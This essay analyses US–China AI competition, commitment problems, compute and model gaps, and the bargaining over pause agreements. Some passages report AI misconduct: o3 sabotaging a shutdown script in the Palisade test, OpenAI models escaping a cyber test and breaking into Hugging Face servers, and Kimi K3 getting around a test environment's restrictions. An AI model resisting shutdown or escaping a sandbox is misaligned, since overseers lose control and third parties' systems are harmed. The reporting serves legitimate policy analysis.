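The leader could try to reassure the laggard by promising to share the benefits of AI or not to exploit its lead. But it may have little reason to keep the promise once it is much stronger. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a party cannot credibly promise to keep it once the balance of power has shifted.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) uses the idea to explain preventive wars. Since war is costly, some peaceful settlement always exists that both sides would prefer. But a rising state cannot bind itself to that settlement, because it will be able to demand more later. The declining state may then attack while it still has the advantage. In Fearon's account, it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept even if its rival never attacked.

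Fearon's main example is 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War on its own.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind several kinds of conflict: a large, rapid shift in power breaks a deal that both sides would otherwise prefer. In the simplest version, a war destroys a fraction *d* of everything at stake, and the rising side's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining side fights now when

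Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If a war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough, because even certain defeat later would be a smaller loss than fighting now.

Powell's model is about war, but the reasoning also applies to a race that carries a risk of disaster. If *d* is the 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues used, the threshold is about 18 percentage points. In the second table of the first section, the leader had an 80% chance of winning. A common ceiling would cut that to 50% by letting the laggard catch up, and this 30-point shift is above the threshold. The leader would therefore rather race while it is ahead, even if the laggard sincerely promises to respect the ceiling, because nothing would hold the laggard to that promise once the two were level.

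A freeze avoids this shift, but it is then the laggard that has to trust the leader to keep the agreement when a decisive technology is within reach, and the leader will be closer to it. If the leader breaks out, the laggard cannot enforce any earlier promise to share, so it may prefer to race now, while it is only a year behind. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that such commitment problems also create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

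The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Powell discusses a model, also by Fearon, in which states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. If each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, the states keep making concessions and never fight. If one concession includes a mountain pass that suddenly improves an army's chances, they may fight over it. AI capability is similar because states would bargain over it and it would also give them bargaining power. A ceiling that rises in small steps would let each side adjust. Small steps would help much less if one system gave its owner a decisive advantage, as many people expect of superintelligence.

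Fearon's solution is to transfer some sources of power instead of promising how they will be used. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains. In an AI agreement, handing over chips at the start would be more credible than promising to share profits later, but it would also make the laggard stronger and bring back the leader's problem.

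Fearon argued in *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998) that when states expect to deal with each other far into the future, agreements are easier to enforce, but states also bargain harder over the terms. A freeze that might last for decades therefore gives the laggard more reason to hold out for a ceiling and the leader more reason to refuse one.

### What moves the gap during a slowdown

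The first table assumes that each side's progress depends only on its own permitted speed. In practice, an agreement might limit the training of new models while other things keep changing.

A state can keep accumulating chips during a freeze, for example. Suppose the leader spends a two-year freeze building data centres, then resumes at 4 units a year while the laggard resumes at 2. The gap would double from 2 units to 4 within a year. If the laggard did the building instead, it would catch up within a year. In testimony for Anthropic to a US Senate committee, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In 2026, Anthropic also described compute as the most important ingredient of frontier models and urged the United States not to squander its advantage. Anthropic has an interest in this argument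 because it competes with Chinese developers, but a freeze that ignored chips would clearly leave out a large part of the competition.

Methods move in the other direction, usually from the leader to everyone else. Arbel and Tokson give several examples. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept its methods mostly secret. Competitors could still see that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1.

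A laggard can also train its model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, ran distillation campaigns with more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A limit on training runs would not stop distillation unless it also covered access to existing models.

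Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so copying one requires no deception. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, so the four-month figure may somewhat understate the gap. Open releases still limit how far any state with enough chips to run them can fall behind.

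Copying changes the effects of the agreements in the first table. Suppose the laggard advances 2 units a year, 1 from its own research and 1 from copying, and that copying closes half of the remaining gap each year. If the leader then speeds up to 3 units a year, the laggard eventually reaches 3 as well, but the gap grows from 2 units to 4 before it settles. The leader's acceleration therefore speeds up the laggard, as Arbel and Tokson argue, without preventing the gap from growing.

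If both sides instead halve their own research and copying continues, the gap shrinks towards 1 unit. This is one year of progress at the new speed, so the slowdown no longer widens the gap when it is measured in time. If research stopped but copying continued, the laggard would close almost 40% of the gap in the first year and more than 60% in two. A leader that wants to freeze the gap therefore has to protect its models and methods as well as stop training.

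Leads in manufacturing last longer than leads in methods. Arbel and Tokson point to stealth aircraft and to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process for making the most advanced chips. Leaders in both have stayed ahead for decades because they invested heavily and have practical knowledge that is hard to copy. A long freeze on training would therefore tend to erode a lead in methods but leave a lead in chipmaking largely intact.

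## Is the United States ahead of China, and in what?

The United States is far ahead of China in computing power and a few months ahead in the quality of its best models. China is ahead in electricity, manufacturing and open-weight models. An agreement can therefore disadvantage either side more, depending on what it limits.

### Compute and chips

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, which are a chip's peak speed divided by that of the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Peak speed allows a rough comparison between countries, though ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that it is an incomplete guide on its own. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

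Epoch AI estimated these figures mainly from customs records, which is possible because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. A Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, adds that China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many of them are weaker models. It also puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%, so the gap is growing. Customs records probably miss some smuggled chips, and they cannot show which chips Chinese companies rent in other countries.

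The gap in chip production is even wider. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia. Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Huawei's total output of computing power would therefore be roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

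Export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer cannot fit as many transistors onto a chip as Nvidia's can. Huawei plans to compensate by making bigger chips, linking thousands of them into one system and, from 2030, stacking circuits vertically. Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to be about four years behind Nvidia in 2030, because Nvidia is improving too. Huawei cannot meet demand at home, and Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that it had put off selling AI chips abroad.

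The two countries' largest data centres differ by a similar factor. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They identified the cooling units on each building in satellite images, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and inferred how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales from about four months before each building opened to estimate which chips it held. They estimated the site's total capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The top of that range is about 12% of Colossus 2's capacity.

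Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, and Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest site in August 2024 was Google's, with about 80,000 H100-equivalents, so Horinger is about two years behind the record. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, while the world record has been doubling every seven months.

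### Models

The gap between the best models is much smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. China therefore leads the United States in open-weight models by about three months.

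The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until a better model comes out, so the increase doesn't mean that Moonshot has slowed down. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The lag was 52 days counting from that date, which seems fairer for comparing countries. But American companies may have reached the same score earlier with models they had not released, and *How far behind are open models?* found larger gaps on private tests than on public ones.

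In cybersecurity the gap is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* rates models on a scale that combines cybersecurity tests. In October 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), scored 160. Closed models passed that level between March, when GPT-5.4 scored 157, and April, when GPT-5.5 scored 162. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some scores come from only a few tests. The comparison also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

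US officials describe the same gap in more alarming terms. In a joint report on Chinese models published in November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second House committee argued that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Their evidence was an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That gap is close to Epoch AI's estimate of six or seven months. The stronger point is that six months is not a safe distance when anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

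Language models are only part of the field. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) calls Seedance, made by the Chinese company ByteDance, the best video-generation model in the world.

### Adoption, electricity and industry

The House report is mostly about how Chinese models spread. The committees requested documents from the American companies Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committees concluded that such models were already widely used because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. This is good evidence about why companies choose them, but it doesn't measure how many do, and the committees found much of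 the use hard to track.

Open release also helps a developer that is short of chips. Moonshot launched an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could run the model on their own chips. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) describes this as turning other firms' computing power into an advantage.

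China's clearest lead is in electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 2.4 times as much as the United States in 2025 and plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. By comparison, Horinger's computers use about 0.17 gigawatts. China is limited more by chips than by electricity, while new data centres in the United States can wait years for transmission lines and transformers. Even so, American data centres will have 56 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, compared with just over 24 in China, according to Everlyn and colleagues. These figures cover data centres of every kind, not just those used for AI, and published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15.

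China also installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which gives it bargaining power over American manufacturers that need them. It trains a large share of the world's leading AI researchers, although many of them work in the United States. American developers have much more private capital, while leading Chinese developers run at heavy losses with help from state funds, according to the House committees.

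It is harder to say who is ahead in using AI across the economy. Everlyn and colleagues put the monthly users of ByteDance's chatbot Doubao at 345 million. But a popular chatbot does not necessarily make factories or offices more productive. China's industrial base may matter more if the largest gains come from AI in physical production.

### Why a large compute gap can produce a small model gap

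The compute gap looks larger than the model gap partly because it is measured as a ratio, while the model gap is measured in time. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI compute added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a stock of chips takes a little over two years to become 7.2 times as large, the ratio between the American and Chinese shares. The United States is therefore about two years ahead in compute, still much more than the three-month gap in models.

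Copying accounts for some of the rest, and the House committees attribute much of China's apparent progress to distillation from American models. Chinese developers have also used chips not counted in the official Chinese total, including smuggled Nvidia chips and chips rented in data centres just outside China (Parekh 2026, in *AI*).

A country's total compute is also a poor measure of how much one developer can use to train one model. Several American companies compete for the country's chips, and they use many of them to serve customers. A Chinese developer needs only enough chips for its own training run, and can then release the weights and let others run the model for users.

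Finally, tests can make models look closer than they are, because scores bunch together near the top of a test until a harder test replaces it. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared open and closed models across several generations of tests, setting the best result in each generation to 100. On tests from the GPT-4 period, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 came within about 1.5 points of GPT-4o in December 2024. Interconnects, an American newsletter on open models, argues that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up.

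### Is the gap closing?

The evidence points in both directions, partly because people are measuring different things. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, put the gap in cybersecurity at four to seven months for recent open-weight models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In Raschka's data, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Three models are weak evidence of a trend, but they are consistent with the British result.

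Chinese executives have often been more cautious than American politicians. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) described Chinese technology leaders playing down expectations of catching up soon. In late November 2026, Parekh expected the American lead to grow from 3–6 months to about nine months, because Washington and American developers had just acted against smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation at the same time. Measurements of released models would take months to reflect this, so the 93-day lag isn't evidence against the forecast.

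Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-run lead as depending more on economics than on ability, since developers need revenue to pay for the next model. Cheap open-weight models attract users but earn less from each one. A laggard could therefore keep up in test scores for several years, then fall behind because it could no longer afford to build new models.

The United States' lead over China has probably narrowed recently in models but is still widening in compute. American officials can cite the shrinking model lead as a reason not to slow down, while Chinese officials can cite the growing compute gap as a reason to fear a freeze.

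### Who gives up more under each limit

Suppose an agreement barred everyone from training a model on more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million, so SpaceX could use less than a tenth of it for a training run, while Horinger would be unaffected. The United States would give up more, although its companies could still use their other chips to serve customers and run small experiments. If the agreement instead froze the size of each side's largest training run, China would give up more, because it would lose its chance to catch up while American developers continued at their present scale. That chance is not very good, however, if Somala and Bye are right about the next four years.

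China would give up more than the United States under an agreement to restrict open-weight releases. It would lose its main way of winning foreign users and of getting around its shortage of chips. The largest American developers already keep their best models closed, and they would no longer have to compete with cheap Chinese ones. American companies that use Chinese models would pay more, but the commercial benefit to American developers would give China a reason to doubt that the proposal was about safety.

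The safety case for restricting open release is still strong for some models. Bogaart and colleagues report that, in an experiment, GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. China would lose much less from a limit on releasing the weights of models with dangerous cyber abilities than from a ban on all open release. China may also value open release less than it seems to, since the House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

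Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute, with 72 in the United States and 10 in China. If the stock grows 2.5-fold in a year, and the United States gets 78% of the new units and China 10%, the United States would have 189 units and China 25. The ratio would barely change, from 7.2 to about 7.6, but the difference would grow from 62 units to 164. A freeze at the start of the year would prevent the United States from adding 117 units and China from adding 15. It would also keep China in second place, so China would probably object even though it would give up fewer chips.

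The unit in the agreement also matters, because a limit on the number of chips would favor the United States. If each side could add a million chips a year, the United States could buy Nvidia's B300s and add about seven times as much compute as China could with Huawei's best chips. A limit in H100-equivalents would remove this advantage. China would need about seven times as many chips to reach the same limit, but its electricity supply would help it run them. The range for Horinger suggests that estimates from satellite images can be wrong by a factor of two, so inspectors would have to count the chips.

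A limit on AI in factories and robots would probably set China back more than the United States, because China has more factories in which to use them. It would do little to prevent loss of control of a frontier model in a data centre, so it wouldn't make either country much safer. A limit on using AI systems to do AI research would improve safety more and would set the United States back more, since it has the compute to run many more of these systems.

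### Can the two sides trade?

Because the costs fall on different sides, a package could succeed where each part would fail. Suppose each of two limits is worth 4 to both countries in added safety. A ceiling on training compute costs the United States 6 and China 2. A limit on releasing dangerous weights costs the United States 1 and China 5. The numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern above:

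| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Ceiling on training compute** | 4 − 6 = −2 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| **Limit on open-weight release** | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 − 5 = −1 |
| **Both limits** | 1 | 1 |

The United States would reject the first limit if it were offered alone, and China would reject the second, but both gain from the package. China's half is easier to check, because everyone can see when a company publishes a model's weights, whereas a company could hide a training run. The United States would therefore know quickly if China broke its half, but China would need inspections to know the same about the United States. But nobody can recall weights after their release, whereas a developer can restart idle chips at any time.

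The two countries could trade many other things. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 positions that a country can hold. It distinguishes between hosting an activity and being home to the company that owns it, neither of which guarantees that a government controls it. The two governments have already linked different parts of the chain. According to SemiAnalysis, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said that resuming sales of Nvidia chips had been necessary to restart Chinese shipments of critical materials.

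The opposing view is that compute matters so much more than everything else that China has nothing of equal value to offer. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have a narrow window in which to pull ahead. The case is strongest if AI systems take over most research. The country with more compute could then run more artificial researchers and use them to improve its models, chips and robots, until China's present advantages mattered little. In the example, if the United States lost 10 instead of 6 from the ceiling on training, the package would be worth −3 to it and the trade would fail.

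So far, the evidence is against the strong version of this view. A sevenfold advantage in compute has given the United States a lead of only a few months in released models. That compute also depends on foreign suppliers. Taiwan packages nearly all of the chips, and the United States imports some of its electrical transformers from China, so a country with power over these inputs also has some power over US compute.

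Automated research could change this. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored above the trend for earlier models. They mention that AI's contribution to research could speed up progress, but stress that the score is a single data point. If compute becomes decisive, each year the United States will have less to gain from a trade and China will have less to offer. China therefore has a reason to seek a bargain early, while an American government that expects this has a reason to wait.

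## What changes if the two governments disagree about how dangerous AI is?

The effect depends on which government is more afraid. Roussel and colleagues leave unequal beliefs about *C*, the cost of a catastrophe, to future work, but their thresholds can still be applied to this case. The calculation below extends their example and is not one of their results. It keeps the gap of 0.2 and the 15% risk from racing.

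| Leader's *C* | Laggard's *C* | Stable outcome | Leader's chance of winning | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 1.75 | Both pause | 73% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.5 | Leader pauses, laggard races | 56% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 3 | Both pause, or both race | 73% | 0% or 15% |

The average *C* is 1.75 in every row, but only the first row guarantees a joint pause. In the second row, the laggard's *C* is below 1.57, the level at which it would join a pausing leader, so it races. The leader pauses anyway, which lowers its chance of winning by 17 percentage points. Even if the leader's *C* were 30, the outcome would be the same. In the third row, each state will pause if it expects the other to.

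So the laggard's fear matters more here than the leader's, because the pause in this model freezes a gap that already favors the leader. More generally, the fear that matters most is that of the side the agreement would set back. If the pause instead let the laggard catch up, so that each side had an even chance of winning, the leader would prefer to race alone unless its *C* was above about 1.75, while the laggard would keep to the pause at any *C*.

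The outcome also depends on what each state believes about the other's fear. In the third row, the leader does better by pausing if it thinks there is more than a 19% chance that the laggard will pause, and the laggard needs only a 13% chance that the leader will, so a little reassurance would be enough. The first row is more fragile. The leader will pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard gains by joining only if it is at least 78% sure of that. If it doubted the leader's sincerity, it could end up racing against a leader that was about to stop.

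Governments may also disagree more about how likely a catastrophe is than about how bad it would be. A state with a *C* of 3 that puts the risk from racing at 5% would make the same decision about joining a pause as a state with a *C* of 0.33 that puts the risk at 15%, if racing brought both the same speed. A government can therefore sincerely call extinction unacceptable and still act like one that is much less concerned about it, because it thinks extinction is less likely.

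### What China has said and done

Chinese regulators have written about loss of control since 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that a safety framework issued in September 2024 under the country's internet regulator said nobody could rule out future AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself and seeking power. The 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence as the first step in this scenario, and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. An expert commentary on the regulator's website then connected the principle to human survival.

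In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers have to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by their agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk, which is closer to an ordinary engineering problem than the scenario in the frameworks is. In August a foreign ministry official said that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

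Senior politicians have mostly been less specific. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar remarks, including a warning about "reckless competition" from Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang in January 2025. MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to coordinate on AI risk, chose the quotations to show that China is willing to do so. The list is good evidence that Chinese leaders have said such things, but it doesn't reliably show how much weight they give them.

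In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published 青原 (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It said that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. The byline, Qing Yuan in English letters, gives no title or office.

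*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post also gives two reasons for caution. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand the key phrase more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. Eleven days later, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), on the journal's website, repeated the warning word for word, so the editors were evidently comfortable with it.

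The rest of the essay makes it harder to read as a change of mind. The warning takes up one sentence, at the end of a paragraph about deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The essay then criticises "certain countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs. It argues for firm safety limits but also room for industry to experiment, and it suggests that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive matters such as climate warnings and disaster relief. It never calls for slower development. A government could hold all these views with a *C* well above or well below 1.57.

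Some officials seem to worry more about other dangers. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart. That fear would fit a government that puts domestic order first, which might regulate AI strictly without wanting any limit on how capable it becomes.

Chinese researchers go further than their government in warning about AI. MIRI notes that Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments and told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Andrew Yao, one of the country's best-known computer scientists, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Both help lead China's AI safety institute, founded in 2025. Zeng told 人民日报 (2026), the Communist Party's main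 newspaper, *People's Daily*, that it would be better to slow down slightly and lay a solid foundation for safety than to rush. The paper was therefore willing to print an argument for restraint, though in a researcher's words.

Companies do not necessarily share their government's view. Chinese developers seem to jacquesthibs to take AGI seriously now, but not yet superintelligence. The developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". People who expect AI to match human abilities but not far exceed them have less reason to fear losing control of it.

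### What the United States has said and done

The Trump administration has been more dismissive in public. In February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the president compared fears of a catastrophe to "hoaxes" and said that people who wanted to slow AI development were trying to stop American progress.

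The US administration's actions suggest more concern. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes a "secret, de facto licensing system" for frontier models that the administration built over a few months. The government used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. On 29 September, the White House secured a voluntary safety agreement with leading companies, according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed on "some joint guardrails". China's short record of the meeting added little detail.

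It isn't clear that loss of control was the main reason for any of this. A government that feared only foreign hackers or terrorists would also want to see powerful models before their release, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's agenda for talks with China reportedly centred on keeping such models away from non-state actors. The administration probably believes frontier AI is dangerous in some respects, but it is harder to tell whether it believes people could lose control of the technology.

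American researchers are much more alarmed than their president. The letter from AI company employees had more than 1,300 signatures by September, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. The public is also worried. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, ran that poll, but Reuters and Ipsos separately found that 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity.

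"The leader's belief" could therefore mean several things. Hubinger and his colleagues resemble the alarmed leader in the second row of the table, while the president's words are closer to the third row, where the leader is the less worried side. Based on official statements alone, the third row fits at least as well as the second, although many Americans picture the second, with a responsible United States facing a reckless China. The third row is also the more hopeful of the two, because a joint pause could hold there.

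A government's behaviour is a better guide to its *C* than its statements, but it reveals more about the leader than about the laggard. In the example, a leader with a *C* above 0.70 would pause even if its rival kept racing. The United States has not paused, which suggests that its *C* is lower, at least if its lead is as comfortable as the model assumes. If the two countries were level, racing would show only that its *C* was below about 2.16. A laggard facing a racing leader keeps racing until its *C* reaches 3.63, so China could be quite fearful and still race. Only its response to an American pause would show whether its *C* is above 1.57.

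### Why warnings fail to persuade

China has reason to distrust American warnings about AI, because the United States is ahead and gains from the restraint it recommends. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, writes that Beijing has dismissed some of these warnings as "fearmongering" and sees the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back.

The model partly supports this suspicion. A joint pause is the leader's best outcome at any *C*, so a leader would ask for one however dangerous it believed AI to be, and the laggard can learn nothing about the leader's beliefs from the request. Pausing alone is more informative, because in the example it benefits only a leader with a *C* above 0.70.

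The same logic explains a condition that Chinese state television set out in August 2026. According to the Center for American Progress, the broadcaster said in a post that the United States should first prove that its rules bind its own companies. It also wanted the two sides to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition. Rules that restrict only the leader's companies put the leader at some disadvantage, so they are harder to dismiss as a trick. The American licensing system fits this description, since it restricts American models and exempts Chinese open-weight ones. But the administration has kept the rules secret, so they provide much less reassurance than they could.

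American distrust takes a different form. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty while the Communist Party ignored it at home. They say China also knows that it is behind in models and hardware, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down while it sped up.

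In the model, a laggard with a *C* of 1 prefers a joint pause to a joint race but does best by racing while the leader pauses, so it would sign an agreement and then break it. A laggard with a *C* of 2 would sign the same agreement and keep it, and the leader could not tell the two apart by their speeches. Their willingness to accept inspections would be a better guide, because inspections would hurt a cheat much more than an honest signatory.

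Dodge and Hochberg assume that China is the first kind. Their evidence comes mostly from other countries and other fields, such as German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, Soviet violations of arms control treaties, and China's record on trade. That history is a reason to insist on verification, which they consider almost impossible for AI, but it is weak evidence of what Beijing believes. Their description of Chinese aims also fits the *Qiushi* essay poorly. A laggard trying to trap the leader in a slowdown would presumably propose one, but the essay calls for open cooperation, an end to export controls, and help for developing countries. Their argument about diffusion is stronger, since spreading technology would help a laggard even without a treaty to slow development.

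They also acknowledge the danger. They describe a test by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. They conclude that, in layman's terms, AI is developing "a mind of [its] own", yet they still recommend going as fast as possible. More evidence of danger would probably not change their advice, because they doubt that a rival would keep its word.

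The two kinds of distrust reinforce each other. Thompson (2026) reports in *How China Thinks About AI* often hearing that the United States cannot slow down because China will not, and says many who make this argument admit they are not experts on China. Bessent made the same argument in September. If both sides reason this way, each will keep racing and so confirm the other's expectation that it won't slow down.

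Smith therefore thinks that advocates of safety need to make China "properly scared". This is the right target in the table, since only more fear on the laggard's side turns the second row into a joint pause. But the warning would come from the United States, which stands to gain if China heeds it. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests showing China what American developers have observed and how they are responding. Evidence that Chinese researchers can check for themselves requires less trust in American motives.

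### Whose accident does Beijing fear?

Evidence can also persuade people of something its source did not intend. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They inferred that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face might hold material from the test and broke into its servers. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame for AI possibly getting out of control?") (钟言, 2026), published on the *Qiushi* website, compared the models to a student who climbs out of an exam to search the teacher's office for the answers.

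The commentary took the risk of losing control seriously but blamed the United States, arguing that the incident proved American policy lets the market lead and pays too little attention to safety. It also criticised the European Union for regulating too strictly, and recommended improving governance while continuing to develop AI. The incident raised the author's estimate of the danger without giving China any reason to slow down.

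The Center for American Progress claims more broadly that the Chinese Communist Party probably sees the greatest risk in an American laboratory rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors, and believes its own laboratories are under control. The think tank gives no source and seems to have inferred this from the party's interest in staying in power. The *Qiushi* commentary supports the claim. State Security Minister Chen Yixin's warning that American models threatened China's critical infrastructure supports it less, because people could use a model for an attack without losing control of it.

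There is also evidence that Beijing's confidence has limits. It would hardly need guidelines on what to do when its laboratories' agents misbehave if it fully trusted those laboratories. The Straits Times reported that Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment in August 2026. The claim is therefore plausible as a matter of degree, but much less plausible if it means that Beijing sees no danger at home.

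Even a moderate version would change China's payoffs a great deal. Suppose the laggard in the example believes that its own racing is perfectly safe, while the leader's carries a 15% risk. Racing then makes the laggard more likely to win and a catastrophe less likely, since the dangerous competitor wins less often. The laggard does best by racing at any *C*, and the more it fears a catastrophe, the more it gains by racing. If the leader races, the laggard gains 0.12 by racing instead of pausing when its *C* is zero, and 0.18 when its *C* is 3.

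Such a laggard would care a great deal about what the leader does. With a *C* of 3, it gets −0.06 if both race and 0.44 if it races while the leader pauses. It would also prefer a joint pause, worth 0.27, to a joint race, so it could gain from talks, but it would see no safety reason to keep its side of the deal. Less extreme beliefs have a similar effect. A laggard that thinks its own racing carries a 5% risk, with the same gain in speed, would stick to a joint pause only if its *C* was above 6.7, compared with 1.57 if it puts that risk at 15%.

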